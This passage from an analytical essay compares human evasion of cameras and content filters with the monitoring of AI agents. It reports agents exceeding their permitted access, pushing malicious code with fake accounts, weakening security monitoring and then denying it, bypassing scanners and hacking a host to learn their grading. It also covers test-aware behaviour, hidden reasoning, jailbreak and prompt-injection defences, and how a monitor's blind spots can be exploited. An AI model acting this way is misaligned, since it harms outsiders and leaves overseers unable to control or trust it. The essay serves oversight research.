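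Most of the eight cases support the paper. Face paint, masks, misspellings and puns are easy to see, and some are meant to be seen. In the paper's best-known example, researchers altered stop signs to fool self-driving cars. Knocking the sign over is much easier, takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. People have found an equally simple way to block Flock's cameras. OPB describes a man called O'Rourke who blocks one by holding up a sign on a rake, an idea he got from someone in Florida who used a pool skimmer.

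An attacker can also change nothing and hope that the model makes one of its ordinary mistakes. Gilmer and colleagues call this the "test set attack", after the examples that researchers set aside to measure a model's normal error rate. Some Australian children passed age checks because of such mistakes, without trying to fool anyone. Many defences against small changes to the input raise the normal error rate, so they could let more of these children through an age scan.

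A defence against one kind of change does not necessarily work against another. The leading defence for a standard set of handwritten digits had withstood many attacks of the kind it was designed to resist, but it failed completely when Gilmer and colleagues altered only the background.

The paper also points out that a defender has a large advantage when the attacker must move first, because the defender can collect the attacker's examples and train on them. Three years later, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues made much the same argument about altered photographs.

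Those photographs are also the best counterexample to the paper's main complaint, although the tools came out after it. Someone who posts a holiday picture wants to look normal in it, so they have to start from that picture and change it only slightly. How much change is acceptable is still a matter of taste. LowKey's changes were easier to see than those of Fawkes and protected people much better. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, adds that studying small changes can be useful basic research even without an immediate security purpose.

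### Attackers who guess

Gilmer and colleagues argued mainly from examples of what an attacker would sensibly do, whereas Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of what attackers had done. A gradient shows how much each small change to an input would move the model's score, and many computed attacks work by following it. The project grew out of a seminar where people from industry remarked that "real attackers guess".

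The team first searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that anyone had traced to a computed attack. They then obtained data from a security company whose software looks for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the software was uncertain about some 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades.

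This is good evidence that simple methods work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses complicated ones. A computed attack that succeeded completely would make the software classify the page as harmless with high confidence, so the page would not be among the uncertain ones. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge the general difficulty in their slides, where they answer "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

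In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings were hidden from them. The winning team needed only 320 queries to the detector but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied on what they knew about phishing. Researchers usually measure the effort of an attack in queries, which leaves out the attacker's time. Of 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning or defences against them, and only three of those gave any cost in money.

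Attackers also have to get past a whole system, and the model is only one part of it. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and most attacks fail in the early ones, which don't necessarily use machine learning. Attackers may learn the result late, and Apruzzese and colleagues note that they may not even know a model was involved. An operator can therefore make evasion harder by giving less feedback. This also hurts honest users, such as creators who disguise harmless words because they have to guess which ones are penalized.

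The cases mostly fit this account. In Petrelli and colleagues' tests, dusty goggles worked better than hats fitted with electronics, and Australian children relied on false birth dates far more than on disguises. As recently as May, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeated that there was no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to get past network monitoring software.

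### noRecognition as a counterexample

Swearingen's project counts against a strict reading of the title *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. He works in security rather than at a university, and he sells clothes with computed patterns to the public. The site hamradio.my says part of his system uses gradients, while TechSpot describes a program that learns by trial and error. Either way, he computes his attacks and wants to avoid real cameras. The patterns are very conspicuous, so they don't count against Gilmer and colleagues' point about invisible changes.

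Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) gives a fuller and less flattering account of the Toyota Yaris test. The Flock camera detected the unwrapped car as a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. Swearingen says the camera saves no picture if its confidence is below 75%. The camera still detected the car with the pattern on its bodywork, and at times the wrap seemed to make no difference. It failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view through them.

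Covering the windows added more of the pattern, but it also hid a normal feature of a car. A car with covered windows is more like a knocked-over stop sign than a subtly altered picture. To separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of hiding the windows, the team would have needed to cover the same area with a plain wrap, as Swearingen does with black garments in his simulations. The team could apparently also see the camera's confidence as they worked, which an ordinary driver can't.

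The test was also staged. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposed real-world attacks and finds that academics carried out some of them without malice, so it is unclear who would want to do the same in real life. noRecognition has paying backers, so that doubt hardly applies to it, but there is no documented case of a backer escaping a camera.

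Swearingen's project may matter more as a sign that computed attacks are getting cheaper. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers choose the cheapest method that works, which has long meant guessing. Swearingen built his system at home, using AI throughout, according to Fast Company Middle East. If AI makes computed attacks cheap enough, they should become more common by the same economic reasoning.

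### Testing against people who adapt

A list of banned hashtags would block every post in a test that used only the banned spellings. Researchers have often tested defences for language models in a similar way, by reusing old attacks. These defences are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to provide help that its developer prohibits, or prompt injections, in which someone plants instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page.

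Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 of these defences with attacks adapted to each one. The original papers for most of the defences reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The researchers allowed themselves a great deal of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all.

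Apruzzese and colleagues care more about the effort, and see value in a defence that stops only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. Both approaches are reasonable. A filter that a well-funded laboratory can break may still stop most spammers, but it is a bad choice where a single successful attack would be a disaster.

Safeguards improved during 2025. The International AI Safety Report (2025), in its second update, found that prompt injections were succeeding less often, but that sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half of the time when given ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a safeguard could block about 93.3% of them and still have this failure rate, since the chance of blocking all ten would be 0.933¹⁰, or about 0.5.

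Britain's AI Security Institute found jailbreaks that worked across a range of harmful requests in every system it tested, but the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that safeguards against biological misuse took five hours to defeat, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance, and Davies attributes the gains to engineering investment. Similarly, the developers that improved most on masks were probably those that had worked on the problem.

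Results from 2026 are more mixed. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) presents a guard for AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) and tests it against attacks adapted to the finished version. The guard cut the attackers' success rate from 43.3% to 8.3% in the privacy and data flow category, but only from 53.3% to 43.3% in specification integrity. Some newer defences check what an agent does instead of the text it reads. In June, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reported that it was still unknown whether these would withstand strong adapted attacks.

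### What a higher catch rate costs

The drawbacks of a stricter system depend heavily on how rare violations are. In a hypothetical example, a platform receives a million posts, 5,000 of which break its rules, and it can either keep its present filter or switch to a stricter one.

| | Present filter | Stricter filter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 70% | 90% | +20 points |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 1% | +0.9 points |
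| Violations caught | 3,500 | 4,500 | +1,000 |
| Innocent posts flagged | 995 | 9,950 | +8,955 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 22% | 69% | +47 points |

A false positive rate of 1% produces many wrong flags because 199 posts follow the rules for every one that breaks them. The platform wrongly flags about nine more posts for each extra violation it catches. That may be worth it for posts that encourage suicide, especially if a person checks each flag before the platform removes the post. It would be hard to justify for captions that break a rule about advertising. Checking also costs more, because the number of flagged posts rises from 4,495 to 14,450.

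The benefit may not last, either. If evaders switch to a new spelling, the catch rate falls again, while the filter keeps flagging innocent posts that resemble the old spelling. Homophones of censored Chinese words present the same problem.

Making a model more robust involves a similar trade-off. Suppose a hardened model is *a* percentage points less accurate on ordinary inputs and *b* points more accurate on attacked ones, and attackers supply a share *p* of all inputs. If every error is equally serious, hardening the model is worthwhile only when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *a*, or *p* is greater than *a* / (*a* + *b*). In a hypothetical case with a loss of 5 points and a gain of 65, attackers would have to supply more than 5/70, or 7.1%, of the inputs. Gilmer and colleagues cite a comparison of real image models with the same threshold. On most platforms attackers' share is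 presumably far lower, so hardening a model makes sense only if a missed attack is much worse than an ordinary mistake.

### What goes unreported

People seldom report failed evasions, and a garment maker has little reason to publish the patterns that didn't work. This makes evasion look more effective than it is. Some successes also go unreported, which makes it look less effective. For example, a spammer who finds a reliable method will want to keep it secret. Nobody knows whether more failures or more successes are missing from the record.

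Operators could supply some of the missing evidence but rarely do. TikTok, for example, reports what it removes but not what it misses. Masks are the exception, because NIST tested face recognition on masked faces and published the results. Developers' four-month response may have been unusually fast, since the published results gave them a reason to hurry.

Journalists favour strange and photogenic methods. They covered children who fooled age scans with make-up, but few Australian children needed a disguise. Popularity is also a poor guide to whether a method works. Hundreds of thousands of people downloaded Fawkes, many of them after researchers had shown how to defeat it.

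Even an operator with complete logs might not recognise a computed attack. If a detector misses a car, the cause could be a computed pattern, a dirty lens or one of the model's ordinary errors. Apruzzese and colleagues want researchers to develop forensic methods that could tell these causes apart.

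## What the record predicts for monitoring AI systems

Like the operators of surveillance and moderation systems, companies that build AI agents have more activity to oversee than their employees can follow. An agent may spend hours searching files, writing code and sending messages. Developers therefore rely on monitors, which can be people, ordinary programs or other models, to review what an agent does and flag problems.

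A monitor can read an agent's actions, outputs and written reasoning. A log of actions shows which commands the agent ran, though a harmful command may look routine by itself. The outputs are what the agent hands over, such as finished code, where a flaw may sit among thousands of sound lines. The written reasoning, often called the chain of thought, is text the model produces before it acts. Nothing in the eight cases compares with it, since protesters, for example, did not have to write down why they wore masks. The reasoning is usually the easiest of the three to understand, but it can leave things out or give bad reasons.

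Other models do much of the monitoring. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* describes how one of OpenAI's models reviews tens of millions of interactions with the company's internal coding agents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers two approaches. Offline monitoring reviews records after an agent has acted, so it can reveal what the agent did but can't prevent it. Blocking measures, such as sandboxes (closed environments that limit what an agent can reach), are meant to stop the action.

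A company can also defend using a model that it can't prove safe by arguing that monitoring would catch serious misbehaviour in time. Anthropic judges that its safeguards are "likely" to prevent a catastrophe from the forms of misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developer intended) it knows about, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from an unknown fault that runs through all of a model's behaviour.

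The evader is now the monitored model, which may hide its behaviour with or without intending to. Suppose an agent takes a forbidden shortcut 100 times during training. In 60 cases it writes openly about the shortcut, and the monitor notices and lowers its score. In the other 40 it doesn't mention the shortcut and gets full marks. Training will make the open version rarer and the silent version more common, although the agent never planned to conceal anything. OpenAI's researchers have found that penalising bad intentions in a model's reasoning can teach it to hide them instead of behaving better.

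### Predictions from the eight cases

If people's evasions are any guide, the monitoring of AI agents should show these patterns:

1. A fixed monitor gets weaker once a model, or its training, can learn from which attempts succeed. British users got past Discord's age scan within hours because they could see at once whether a trick had worked.
2. Pressure alone produces evasion, even from a model that knows nothing about the monitor. TikTok creators built a whole vocabulary around filters they could only guess at.
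3. A monitor that many developers share is a weakness they all share. Harvey's face paint was designed for one detector, and almost everybody used it.
4. Stored records and second sources of information favour the operator. A single unaltered photograph can undo the work of a cloaking tool.
5. Many misses come from gaps in coverage. Half of the Australian children who kept their accounts said that a platform had never asked for proof of age.

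### Where people and models differ

Developers have powers over their models that no police force or platform has over the people it watches. They choose what a model sees, what it remembers between tasks and what its training rewards. They can also rerun the same model in the same situation with one detail changed.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used a simulation to replay a serious incident from July 2026. It had been testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. In the simulation, telling the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test did not lower the rate of attacks. Investigators can put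 a model through the same situation dozens of times and change the warning each time, which they could not do with a protester passing a police camera.

Logs also let the developer move last, as a face search engine can with altered photographs, unless the agent can tamper with the record.

Other differences favour the monitored model. Running a monitor on everything is expensive, so a company has a reason to use a monitor that is smaller and cheaper than the model it watches. The monitored model may then be faster and more capable than its monitor. Copies of a model also don't have to learn tricks from one another, as Instagram users did with each new spelling. If training gives the model a habit that the monitor misses, every copy has it from the start.

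A private code between copies of a model would be even harder to monitor. Algospeak has to stay readable to a human audience, so moderators can learn it too. Copies of a model that exchange messages have no such audience, so any shorthand they developed need not make sense to anyone else.

*AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes the best-known incident of this kind, in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to collaborate on tasks, sometimes posing as one of its administrators. People could follow the edits afterwards well enough to date the first impersonation to 26 May. The incident is evidence that agents can coordinate in places their developer doesn't expect, but not that they have a code people can't read.

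### Five attempts and one blind spot

The protection a monitor gives depends on whether its misses are independent. Suppose it misses 10% of attempts, and an agent must get five attempts in a row past it. If the misses are independent, the agent's chance of success is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

The misses might instead all come from one blind spot, such as a type of file that the monitor never opens. An agent that uses that type of file for the whole task gets all five attempts through, and one that uses only other types gets none through. An agent that chooses that type by luck one time in ten has a 10% chance of getting all five through, but one that knows about the blind spot can do it every time.

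| Attempts that must all pass | Independent misses | One blind spot, found by luck | One blind spot, known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 10% | 100% |

A 90% catch rate alone is consistent with every column. To tell the columns apart, a developer would have to look at which attempts got through and whether they had something in common.

A second monitor adds less protection if it tends to miss the same attempts as the first. If two monitors each miss 10% of attempts independently, both miss only 1%. But if the second misses half of what the first misses, both miss 5%. Two monitors built from the same model, or trained on the same examples, are likely to overlap. A developer may do better by adding a weaker monitor of a quite different kind, such as a program that watches network traffic.

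Independence doesn't help much if one success is enough to do the damage. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of getting past, the chance that at least one of five does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

Gaps in coverage can matter more than a monitor's catch rate. A monitor that catches 90% of attempts in the work it reads, but reads only 80% of the agents' work, catches 72% overall. Raising its catch rate to 99% would bring the total to about 79%, while extending the original monitor to all of the work would bring it to 90%.

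### What nobody was reading

The evidence from 2026 best supports the prediction about coverage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

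Anthropic announced three of the cases in July, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model did and wrote. The scan had missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Staff noticed this in August while gathering records for METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents. The missing set contained the fourth case, which happened in January.

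The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million (about 1.9%), which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents again and nothing else as serious. A person reading those 9.2 million at one a minute would have needed about 77 years of full-time work. Stored records allowed the January case to come to light some seven months later. The search also shows why a monitor's catch rate is weak evidence about the records that never reach it.

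*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes another gap, which lasted eleven months and affected a classifier related to chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic disclosed the gap, which it had not noticed earlier. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz devotes a section of *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi) to a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

A second source of information, unusual data transfers leaving the research systems, exposed the Mythos 5 incident. UK AISI's security team noticed the transfers on 28 July, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. By then the agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected outsiders in nine of the 43 test runs. The institute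 had deliberately left the internet connection on, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off.

METR began its public list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, alongside its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. In June, the list had 25 cases in which an agent knowingly exceeded its task and deceived somebody about it. In five of these, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. But no agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 25 cases "if applied".

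The list can't include misbehaviour that nobody noticed, so it probably makes agents look easier to catch than they are.

### Agents that weakened their monitoring

By October, agents had interfered with the monitoring itself. In two coding tasks OpenAI described, they treated routine instructions as permission to weaken it. In one, on 3 October, an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol took an instruction not to send Slack messages to cover automated security functions too, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk*. Neither run stopped automatically. ABC News reported that one agent then falsely denied what it had done. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

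If OpenAI's guess is right, pressure to finish a task was enough to cause the agents' behavior, and they needed no special knowledge of the monitor. The company has since revised a review check for its coding agents. A researcher quoted by EconoTimes warned that monitoring is unreliable when the agent being monitored can switch it off. Few evaders in the eight cases could do that, and protesters in Hong Kong, for example, had to saw through a lamppost.

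Evidence also suggests that models can learn from outcomes within a single task. OpenAI reports that a new model in internal use got around a scanner. The company concludes that a model working over long periods can learn an approval system's blind spots. Each step such a model takes could look acceptable even though the sequence leads to something the company would not have approved. Coded eating-disorder videos pose a similar problem for a filter that scores the picture, song and caption separately. OpenAI paused the model's internal use and rebuilt its safeguards to judge whole sequences of actions.

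The model had written, in its reasoning and to the user, that it was bypassing the scanner. Anthropic says that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions in the company's four cases either. So far, agents have often broken rules openly, which makes their written reasoning very useful to a monitor. Whether it stays useful depends partly on training. Another section of Mowshowitz's commentary on Anthropic's report is about exposing models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". Such pressure can teach a model not to disclose what it is doing.

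Agents may also try to discover the rules they are judged by. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that hundreds of OpenAI agents gained internet access during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how they were being graded.

The prediction about shared monitors is harder to check. These incidents mostly involve one company's agents and safeguards, so they don't show what would happen if several developers used the same monitor and an agent found its blind spot.

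### Better behaviour, or a model that noticed the test

Developers decide how much monitoring a model needs partly by testing how it behaves, but a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. In UK AISI's replays of the Mythos 5 incident, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. Anthropic and UK AISI disagree on whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

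An invented example shows why it is hard to tell whether a new model is safer or behaves better only when it suspects a test. An old model attacks in 20 of 100 runs, and its successor attacks in only five of 100. In 75 of its runs, the successor writes that it is probably being tested, and it never attacks in those. All five attacks come from the other 25 runs. The successor looks four times safer overall, but when it doesn't mention a test, it attacks 20% of the time, the same rate as the old model.

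A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. The police tests in London and Cardiff had roughly the opposite flaw, since their volunteers were not trying to evade the cameras. Comparing runs where a model's output mentions the test with runs where it doesn't would give only a rough estimate of the difference in behaviour, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and the two sets of runs may differ in other ways.

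Recognising a test doesn't guarantee good behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but weaker results.

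This makes written reasoning harder to use as evidence. A monitor that reads "these people are simulated" may classify the attack as a harmless exercise, even though the model had no good grounds for the claim. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of a failure, regardless of what the model wrote about simulations.

The problem is at least several months old. Anthropic reported that in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The share was higher in the scenarios that matter most for loss of control, such as those testing whether a model resists being shut down.

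Newer models do not always behave better in tests. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in simulations before its release, OpenAI's model attacked outside targets without permission more often than two of its predecessors. The institute had switched off the model's anti-hacking classifiers, so the result shows what the model attempted but not what it would have achieved with them on.

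### How much depends on limited ability

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as very low, though not fully negligible. Anthropic's August 2026 report raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

METR has reviewed several of these reports. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, but thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR's confidence rested partly on the model having been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is sensible evidence about ordinary use but weaker for a rare situation that hasn't come up yet.

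The October review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), is more critical. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

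Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR says it did not change any conclusions.

If limited ability keeps the risk low, evaluators need to measure that ability well, and this is getting harder. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success to pursue.

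METR had much better access to Anthropic's data for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and again found that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

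### A layer to improve, or a temporary safeguard

On one reading of this record, monitoring is a useful layer of defence that developers can keep improving. Most of the known failures have ordinary fixes, such as reading the transcripts a scan left out or putting the monitor where an agent can't reach it. Developers also have a reason to correct these failures, as face recognition companies did when masks locked out their customers' staff. Dean W. Ball of OpenAI, quoted by thezvi, called for "neither alarmism nor complacency" and for careful measurement and monitoring.

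The other reading is that monitoring is adequate only while models are limited. On this view, each repair removes only the failures that people can see. Mowshowitz writes that a company that patches one marginal issue after another is sitting on a "time bomb". Kapoor and Narayanan say the safety community expects the problem to get harder as agents learn to reason covertly, but they propose a middle ground between that community and cybersecurity specialists.

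The two sides can agree on almost everything that happened in 2026, but they differ on whether success in monitoring today's agents, which often write down what they are doing, is evidence about monitoring agents that don't. The eight cases give the pessimists some support. Keyword filters worked well on people who used the plain word, but that was no evidence of how the filters would do against "unalive". When people wore masks, however, the better face recognition programs learned to work with what remained visible. A developer whose agent stops writing down its reasoning has far more left to work with than those programs did, including the agent's actions, its network traffic and the option of running it again.

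A fair test would measure how often a monitor catches an agent more capable than itself when the agent can't tell the test from real work. There is no agreed way to do this. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the models to game them. She also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. Slowing training reduces the risk even if the monitors are worse than they look.
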